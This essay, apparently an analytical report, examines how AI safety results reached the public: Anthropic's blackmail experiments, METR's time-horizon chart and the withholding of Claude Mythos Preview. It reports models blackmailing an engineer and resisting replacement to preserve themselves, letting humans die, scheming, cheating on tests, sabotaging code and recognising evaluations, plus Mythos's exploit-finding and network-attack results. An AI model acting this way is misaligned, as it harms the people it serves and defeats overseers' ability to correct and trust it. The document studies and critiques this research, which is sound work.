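Anthropic was also open about how it had set up the experiments. Its researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make Claude Opus 4 and an older Claude model more likely to misbehave, and had forced the models to choose between causing harm and failing. They had also put all the important facts close together, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must eventually go off. A model trained on many stories may treat an affair mentioned in the second email as something to use. Anthropic knew of no such misbehavior in real use and expected it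 to be rare.

### How the headlines changed the result

The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* is an accurate article with a misleading headline. In the test, the model found the plan to remove it while reading email; nobody told it. More importantly, the headline omits that the scenario gave the model only two choices, so the result reads like a general rule about what an AI system does when people try to switch it off. The article itself explains this limit, and also that the company was fictional and that Anthropic saw no major new risk.

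The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, reads like a report of something that happened to a person, because it is in the past tense and mentions an engineer. The summary just below it says that the test was fictional.

The word "ability" in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mattered most for publicity, because it presented the blackmail as a skill. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes propensity, a tendency to attempt something, from capability, being able to do it. The blackmail test measured propensity. A language model of 2025 could obviously write a threatening email, so the only news was that this one did so without being asked. Axios soon afterwards reported that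 Anthropic considered the model "so powerful" that it had rated it Level 3 on its four-point risk scale. Axios explained that the rating was mostly about nuclear and biological weapons, but a hurried reader would easily confuse the two findings and conclude that a model had become strong enough to blackmail its makers.

Axios had better grounds for the word "deceive". Apollo Research, an outside group, found that an early version of the model schemed and deceived more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against releasing that version. But the system card reported that when testers told Claude Opus 4 to secretly do something harmful during an ordinary task, it consistently made the harm obvious and was less subtle than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

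Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* went further, saying in its opening sentence that a model "has the ability to blackmail developers" and "isn't afraid to use it".

Reports that Claude resorted to blackmail imply that the model is powerful, even though they describe a failure. To blackmail somebody deliberately, a machine would have to understand what the secret was worth, foresee being switched off, prefer not to be, and plan accordingly. Readers who accept that Claude schemed are crediting it with all of this, which is why Vinsel's idea of criti-hype fits these headlines. If the model was mostly continuing a story in the direction the set-up suggested, its output is evidence of much less. The blackmail rates are also a poor guide to how powerful a model is, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet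 3.6.

Anthropic's June post already used the language of intention found in press coverage, describing models that "chose harm over failure" after calculating the best path to their goals. Fox 5 DC's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, is lurid, but Anthropic had written that most models "were willing to take deliberate actions that lead to death". The station's main change was to leave out the rest of Anthropic's sentence, which specified an artificial setup.

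Something similar had happened to the anecdote in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card that Quanta Magazine complained about. According to Summerfield and colleagues, people took the card to show that GPT-4 had tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to get past a CAPTCHA and lied to the worker about being blind. In fact, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not. The New York Times later used the story in an article on how AI could destroy humanity.

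### Whether the coverage helped Anthropic

All this was arguably good advertising. People who had never tried Claude Opus 4 read that it could go through a company's email, work out who had power over it and act on what it found, which a duller safety result would not have shown them. Almost all the attention went to Anthropic because it had run the test and published the result, though other companies' models would have done much the same. By the time the June study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail as often as Claude Opus 4, the story had been about Claude for a month, and Fortune (2025) retold the Claude test before turning to the other models. Like OpenAI's GPT-2 announcements, the June post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

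But this was odd publicity for a company that sells AI agents, models that use software and take actions on their own. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 as a model that could work for hours without supervision. In June it advised caution about giving current models access to sensitive information with little human oversight, though many customers would want to use them that way. A firm that believed the headlines might reasonably decide not to give Claude access to its email.

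The study alarmed some people in business. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, discussed it on television in 2026, as Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports. She said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In fact, the researchers had given the models the access they used. Her account described misuse of permitted access as hacking, which made the models seem both less trustworthy and more capable. There seem to be no public figures on whether the coverage won or lost Anthropic customers.

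A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). The team member wanted results "visceral enough to land with people", to make the risk salient to those who had never thought about it. The remark supports the view that Anthropic deliberately sought attention, but it weakens the view that the purpose was to sell Claude, unless others in the company had different reasons.

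The remark also helps explain the test's design, since an AI threatening to tell an executive's wife about his affair is easier to describe to a legislator than a table of misbehaviour rates.

Some policy specialists reacted as the team hoped. A commentary from LawAI treated the results as the latest in a steady stream "lending credence to long-standing warnings about rogue AI". In the week after the launch, another article in Fortune (2025) defended Anthropic's openness and raised the possibility that the backlash would make other companies publish less. If it did, the headlines would have done harm that is hard to see, because tests that companies choose not to publish go unreported.

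### The critics and the reply

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the study irresponsible in April 2026. He told Fox Business that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result, that blackmail was the only logical outcome of the set-up, and that the model was in effect following instructions. He added that a year had passed without an example of such blackmail in real use.

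Sacks was right that the researchers had rewritten the prompts. In a post quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, one of the study's researchers, said that after "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude", he was shocked to find that the same prompts worked on every other leading model. This weakens Sacks's argument, because prompts tuned to exploit the quirks of one company's model should not work nearly as well on other companies' models, but Gemini and Grok blackmailed Johnson at high rates without any tuning. It is also hard to see how the model was following instructions when it still blackmailed in 37% of runs after the researchers had told it not to.

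Summerfield and colleagues made a more careful criticism in July 2025, comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and a gorilla called Koko learned over 1,000. The people who raised these animals were devoted to them and noted down the most impressive moments. Then Herbert Terrace of Columbia University recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it, and the field lost its funding.

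The paper by Summerfield and colleagues makes four criticisms of the scheming literature: researchers lean on anecdotes, often omit control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that assumes beliefs and desires. As the paper notes, the blackmail researchers acknowledge in their supplementary material that they closed off other options and put strong pressure on the model. The study therefore shows that models can produce this behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's behaviour at home. They also suggest testing whether models waver in the same way over harmless conflicts, such as which of two desserts to recommend.

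Not all of this criticism applies to the June study. It had control conditions, in which the blackmail disappeared, and it reported rates over hundreds of runs, so unlike much of the ape research, it does not rely on anecdote. The criticism of its language seems to me stronger than the criticism of its design, and headline writers took up that language.

The paper called for better methods on the grounds that the danger is serious, and it warned that work which isn't credible damages the whole field.

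One of the Anthropic researchers answered critics online. The researcher agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic, which the team had stressed repeatedly, but said the aim was to show that models could do something plainly unacceptable without being told to. Anthropic had trained Claude not to behave like this even in far-fetched situations, so the result exposed a failure of training whether or not the situation would ever arise. Some commenters objected that many decent people would also choose blackmail if a story left them no other way to prevent something terrible. The researcher replied that this could not excuse the version without a conflicting goal, where the model had nothing to protect except itself. The LessWrong post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* also defends artificial tests, but recommends measuring how hard researchers had to work to get the behaviour, which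 would have answered Sacks better than any argument about motives.

Another critic rewrote the scenario to be more plausible. In the new versions, a company was moving only one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, and its employees behaved more professionally. Claude resorted to blackmail once in 30 runs, though a third of the runs included no affair for it to exploit. In about half of the runs, it still tried to obstruct the change, often describing it as something like its own death. The critic then deleted a system prompt sentence instructing the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The self-preserving reasoning did not appear in the next ten runs. Deleting the same sentence from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

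These were quick experiments, as the critic said, but both sides can learn from them. A single innocuous-looking sentence could turn the behaviour on, which suggests that it was more a response to cues than a settled drive, but also that a company could include such a sentence by accident.

### What later models do

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic a year after the launch, attributes the blackmail to a gap in the company's safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats without tools. On this account, when the model was given an email account and a crisis, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.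 Anthropic's explanation comes close to accepting the comparison with an actor, but a model that can take on the wrong role while it controls somebody's email is still a problem.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training the model on examples of an AI refusing temptations like those in the tests did surprisingly little, reducing misbehaviour from 22% to 15% on average across three tests. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

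According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. That is a real improvement, but the first of those scores deserve some suspicion because Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

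Publicity may also have made the test less reliable. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's earlier research, probably because they had been trained on transcripts that the company had put online. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models pretrained before the June 2025 study came out, so that none could have encountered the scenario. Newer models' training data may well include many accounts of Kyle Johnson, and a model that recognises a famous test can pass it without being any safer. The researcher who answered the critics said that the team might keep its more realistic scenarios private for this reason.

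The improvement got some coverage, but it seems to have reached fewer people than the blackmail story. When Atkins and Sacks argued about the study in April 2026, Claude models had been scoring zero for about six months, but the Fox Business report of their exchange mentions no later model. Anthropic did not publish its explanation until May, so neither could draw on it. The Ars Technica headline that followed, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), was not reassuring either, and it left out the part of the explanation about Anthropic's own training.

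Models that score zero on this test can still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. One of the paper's five authors works at the AI Security Institute, which had published the comparison with apes a year earlier. These failures are arguably closer to the work companies give AI agents, but they are harder to put in a headline than blackmail over an engineer's affair.

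## METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can do

The blackmail test reached the public as a story about an engineer's affair. The best-known result from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, is a chart. It plots AI models by release date and by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. The line through the points climbs steeply. METR wanted the public to see how fast AI was improving, but investors have used the chart to argue for putting more money into AI.

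The staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2026. Philanthropies pay for most of its work, and AI companies give it free computing but no money. Beth Barnes, its co-founder and chief executive, used to work on safety at OpenAI. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These connections give its chart more credibility than it would have had coming from an unknown blogger.

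### How METR estimates a time horizon

Researchers usually measure AI with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they count a model's successes. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that models do badly on a new benchmark, then improve until they score about as well as the test allows, after which researchers can't use it to compare newer models. No single benchmark worked for all the models from 2019 to 2025. METR wanted one scale that did, and chose the time a task takes a person with the right skills.

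The tasks come mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list of file names takes a person a few seconds, and GPT-2 could already do it. Writing a short script to process a small table of data is a task of medium difficulty. One of the hardest tasks, repairing a neural network whose internal codes for words are scrambled, takes a machine-learning engineer roughly eight hours.

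METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt cannot distort much. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its figures, describes the next steps. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's human time. The curve has this form:

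p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which p is one half. If b were 1, a task a quarter as long as the horizon would have an 80% chance of success, and a task four times as long would have a 20% chance.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work on its own. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR timed came to each task without background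 knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knew the project would be quicker.

Rein said METR concentrated on software partly because the dangers that most concern it depend on skill at software, cybersecurity and AI research. Rein's other reasons were that a computer can check the answers automatically and that AI companies put much of their own effort into these areas. Rein accepted the objection that this focus overestimates what AI can do in other fields. The focus on software probably made the chart more interesting to AI companies, because it measured something they were already trying hard to improve.

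### The figures since March 2025

METR published the chart in March 2025. The paper behind it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), came from a project that Thomas Kwa and Ben West led. It reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), cautioned that the models could not reliably do even relatively low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the trend corresponded to real-world effects.

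METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and the faster trend became clearer. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about three and a half months. At that rate, the length of tasks AI can do grows roughly tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace.

| Model | When METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon |
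|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | about 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | about a working week |

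METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The later figures are also much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that looked much too conservative. In May METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

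The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and the current doubling time of 3.6 months come from The Information (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

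### Who took up the chart

*2026*, a January 2026 essay by the venture-capital firm Sequoia, told founders that AGI had arrived in the form of agents that can keep working at a problem. "If there's one exponential curve to bet on," Sequoia wrote, it was the performance of these agents, and it took the curve from METR. Sequoia extended the seven-month doubling and expected agents to work reliably on tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

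Sequoia's arithmetic roughly works if one starts from the half-hour of reliable work it credited to agents at the time. That starting point is more cautious than METR's 50% figure, and Sequoia used the older, slower doubling time. But it also extended a trend from tasks lasting hours by eleven years, to tasks too long for anyone to time. It ended by telling founders that the ambitious version of their plans had just become realistic.

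It is unclear whether the chart influenced any of Sequoia's own investments. The essay thanks Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and several OpenAI employees for reading drafts, so the firm hardly needed METR to learn what the models could do. Founders and smaller investors without such contacts could learn more from the chart.

Kevin Roose wrote in a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star, that researchers and Wall Street investors had become obsessed with the chart. He said it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the global stock market. He also wrote that company executives had radically changed their strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments. In The Atlantic, Rogé Karma asked whether AI was a financial bubble and presented the chart as evidence that it was not.

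People who worry about AI used the chart too. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast AI 2027, called it the best benchmark for predicting when very capable AI would arrive. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, cited it in a call for "proactive governance" and safeguards against misuse. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI risk. The chart may also have brought new people to the subject. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, wrote in 2025 that it was many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

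Like the blackmail result, the claim changed as people repeated it. Roose described the chart as showing the length of tasks that agents could complete "reliably", although a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, which leaves out task length. It also said the reaction to the February results went from feverish to panicked. In an interview that Thompson quotes, Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff said people were reading too much into the graph in a bunch of ways.

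### Why a disputed measurement spread so far

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin says he thinks the chart is close to worthless. He objects that METR found most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks, that each task had only about three successful human attempts, and that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR also paid bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most people could not expect to win them. METR found that the engineers who maintained its own code finished the same work 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had timed.

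METR also split its tasks by how closely they resembled messy real work, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin suggests that this was arguably the main result, and says that the benchmark would not have had the same impact if METR had publicised this result instead. That is surely right, because a bar chart of failures on messy tasks would have interested mainly specialists, and nobody would have extrapolated it to 2037. Witkin says METR's chart had "memetic energy" because it made a story that people already accepted look rigorous.

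The chart also spread for a reason that is to METR's credit: it uses a unit everybody understands, an hour of work. Rein said that METR wanted the connection between its numbers and the real world to be intuitive. An employer can compare an hour of skilled labour with a wage, but not a score of 87% on an exam. The drawback is that readers who understand the unit at once feel that they have understood the measurement too.

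The other reason the chart drew attention is its straight line. One reader told Witkin that the exact hours hardly mattered, because the graph was getting attention for its steady growth. Later work partly supports this, finding that the trend is more robust than the hour figures that headlines repeat. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

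Witkin had anticipated this defence, arguing that the errors may differ between short and long tasks, which would bend the line as well as move it up or down. ErnestScribbler could not rule that out without knowing whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a tenfold gain on the chart.

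In July 2025 METR also published a randomised trial in which developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower. Roose reports that AI sceptics seized on it as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype. METR lists eleven press items for that month and only two for March, when it published the chart. METR's reputation could evidently draw attention to bad news for the industry as well as good. But METR kept adding points to the chart, and each new model gave people a reason to look at it again. The trial was a single result, and by early 2026 METR estimated that the tools probably did speed developers up.

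### The comparison with Moore's law

In 2026 a researcher who had written one of the tasks in METR's collection argued that the chart probably makes AI more dangerous. The researcher first asked whose decisions it informs. It helps safety researchers plan, but the most widely read pieces about it, including articles in the Times and The Atlantic and Sequoia's essay, put no more emphasis on safety than other writing about AI. Venture capitalists tend to follow one another, so if the most famous firm calls this the curve to bet on, others probably will too.

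The researcher also argued that companies and investors profit from automating work, while everyone shares the risk and some people lose their jobs. A forecast of progress helps those companies and investors plan their spending. The researcher thought it did much less for the public, because people who would be interested in the chart mostly use AI every day and already have a fair idea of what it can do.

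The researcher's case rests mainly on Moore's law, a comparison METR itself has used. Gordon Moore, who co-founded and ran the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate and predicted that this would continue. It did for more than 50 years. Carver Mead, who coined the phrase "Moore's law", said in 1992 that to people living through it the law was really about human activity and what they were allowed to believe. Moore said in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies had accepted the rate as normal and knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly, so they all invested enough to keep up. The researcher thinks METR's line works the same way, as a forecast that companies then set out to meet. This could happen without companies training on METR's tasks or deliberately aiming at the score, though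 the researcher suspects that they do aim at it.

A commenter pointed out that METR published the chart on 19 March 2025, so it cannot have influenced any model released before then. This is a strong objection to part of the argument, since it rules out the chart as a cause of the original six-year trend and of the start of the faster trend in 2024. At most, the chart may have helped progress continue at a pace it had already reached. The commenter also said that AI improves according to scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to its size, data and computing power and do not depend on anybody's will. This is less convincing, because although the laws may be fixed, companies choose how much computing power to buy, and a target could change that choice.

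The comparison with Moore's law is weakest in the law's role as a shared timetable. Chip factories need machines and materials from many suppliers, who must start work years before the chips exist, and the timetable let them prepare for the same next step. A METR researcher answering a similar complaint said that such planning is much harder with time horizons. No laboratory knows in advance how to produce a model with a horizon of, say, 40 hours.

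### METR's reply

This answer responded to a complaint from someone who found METR's figures very helpful for thinking about when advanced AI might arrive, but worried that METR was drawing attention to long, independent work on tasks relevant to AI improving itself. That person thought such work was about the last thing the laboratories should be competing over. Someone else had joked that a company would soon announce it had optimised the very capability that everyone had been told, through a famous graph, not to optimise.

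The METR researcher, who was not speaking for colleagues, conceded that drawing attention to such a measure during a boom almost inevitably adds some hype, but argued that the benefits greatly outweighed it. AI companies already believed, unlike the public, that AI might soon improve itself, and they openly said they were aiming for it. In the researcher's view, METR was therefore telling the public what the companies already thought, and helping policymakers and companies act on it.

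The researcher also described what the world would look like if the work's main effect were investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better at working independently. Businesses would choose AI suppliers by time horizon. Company plans with goals such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter would leak or be published.

None of those signs has clearly appeared, although some evidence points towards a milder version. Roose wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, but gave no example of a decision that either company made for that reason. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both OpenAI and Google now publish figures for the length of task that AI can handle in their own work, so they have at least adopted the unit. But at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from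 METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A company that wanted to use time horizons purely for advertising would be unlikely to have published such low figures.

The listed signs would show if the chart's main effect was on investment, but they could miss a smaller effect, such as a few more funds following Sequoia. Supporting the researcher's claim that the project does more good than harm requires an estimate of that smaller effect, and nobody has one.

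METR made some choices to limit the hype. It did not colour the points by company or publish a ranking. It discussed risks in several parts of the paper, added caveats and ran follow-up studies. It also kept many tasks private, though mainly to stop models from training on them. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that people cannot necessarily hand over to AI every task shorter than a model's horizon, since some are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The researcher mentioned stronger options, such as releasing numbers less often, doing less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of them appealing at the time.

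These measures mostly affect people who visit METR's website or read the paper. Witkin observes that engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly posted screenshots of the graph on social media, and those screenshots don't include the caveats. Leaving out the company colours did more, because it changed the graph itself. But the points are still labelled with the models' names, and most people who follow AI know that Anthropic makes Claude.

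An employee of an AI laboratory said in the same discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much laboratories care about benchmarks. The employee argued that laboratories are now businesses with hundreds of millions of users, and that an ordinary user choosing between two chatbots doesn't know or care about benchmark results. Laboratories do have reasons to care about long tasks and AI research, the employee said, but METR's benchmark has nothing to do with it. Laboratory employees know what their managers discuss, though they also have some reason to play down a race. The employee was also talking about customers, whereas the case against the chart is mostly about investors.

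### Paul Christiano's case for disclosure

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped launch the team that became METR, defended this kind of publication in 2023, two years before the chart. He argued that sharing information about what AI systems can and cannot do makes the world significantly safer, even though it attracts investment. His argument covered test results, the tests themselves and some details of how to build agents, since it is hard to report one without the others.

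Christiano thought most of the benefit comes from avoiding surprise. A company that underestimates its model will not protect it properly against theft, and may wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments tend to respond to dangerous capabilities, so unless there is a dramatic accident, their response will depend heavily on what they know about those capabilities. Clear evidence also makes reckless positions harder to defend. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

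He expected the harm to be much smaller. Many people were already trying to build AI as fast as they could and were running short of computing power and trained staff, so further enthusiasm would add less and less. Outsiders learn a great deal from a published test, but the people pushing hardest learn little because they already work with the models daily. He also thought that progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, with little need for a detailed picture of what models could do, and that slower progress later would partly offset any speed-up now. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the harm.

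Later events support the part of Christiano's argument about outsiders. Wang's remark about a first introduction, the reference in the International AI Safety Report and the prominent attention the chart received in 2026 all suggest that METR told many people something new. The November 2026 update also supports Christiano's view that results about limits are worth publishing, since Newsroom America and Faisal both mentioned the failures of judgement in their headlines. It is harder to name a law or rule that exists because of the chart. The outsiders also included investors, company executives and founders, whom Christiano had counted among the drawbacks.

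Christiano's confidence in agents has held up less well. He thought that systems which take one understandable step at a time were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, and that they might become as useful as a person before anyone saw serious cheating on tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. This weakens his separate claim that faster progress on agents would do little harm, but not the argument about surprise. It even supports that argument, because METR found the cheating by testing the model and then told people.

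AI companies also do not regard all such information as harmless. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Any company has commercial reasons to say this about its secrets, but the explanation fits poorly with the idea that rivals have little to learn. Christiano could fairly answer that one company's research secrets are very different from a public model's score on METR's tasks.

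METR could still publish its main conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the central one, which is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz reports that many readers now expect advanced AI sooner. The redactions removed much of what a rival could copy but left the number people are most likely to repeat, so any effect the assessment has on the race will come mostly from the attention it gets. A worried official and an eager investor can both use that number, but neither can check most of the evidence behind it.

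## The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said that it did not plan to make the model generally available, and that selected organisations would get access through Project Glasswing. Far more people heard about this than about Anthropic's decision six months later to cut evidence from METR's assessment.

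According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune had already reported the model's existence in March after a data leak. Anthropic therefore didn't choose when the public first heard of Mythos, but it did choose how to present its decision to withhold the model.

### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without finding the flaw. The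 model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

The software's maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that doesn't disclose the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later that it knew of it.

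Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, joined as launch partners, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

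Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the decision largely to these hacking skills. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the decision. There are three obvious explanations for Anthropic's choice. The model may have been too dangerous for general use, withholding it may have been marketing, or Anthropic may not have had enough computers to serve the model to everyone. More than one could be true.

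### Independent tests of the danger

The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to the model and had been running the same kinds of hacking test on AI systems since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

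The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. The model was less exceptional on exercises that test one skill at a time. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it was broadly comparable to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the apprentice-level exercises.

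A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace.

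People who maintain widely used software had noticed AI-written security reports improving before the announcement. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the leading Linux developers, who said that these reports had been obviously wrong until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." This is good evidence that the danger was real and that it began before Mythos. Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models soon, so by its own account, withholding Mythos could only give people time to fix their software.

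### How many flaws anyone fixed

It is harder to say how well people used that time. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Most maintainers had had little time to fix them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

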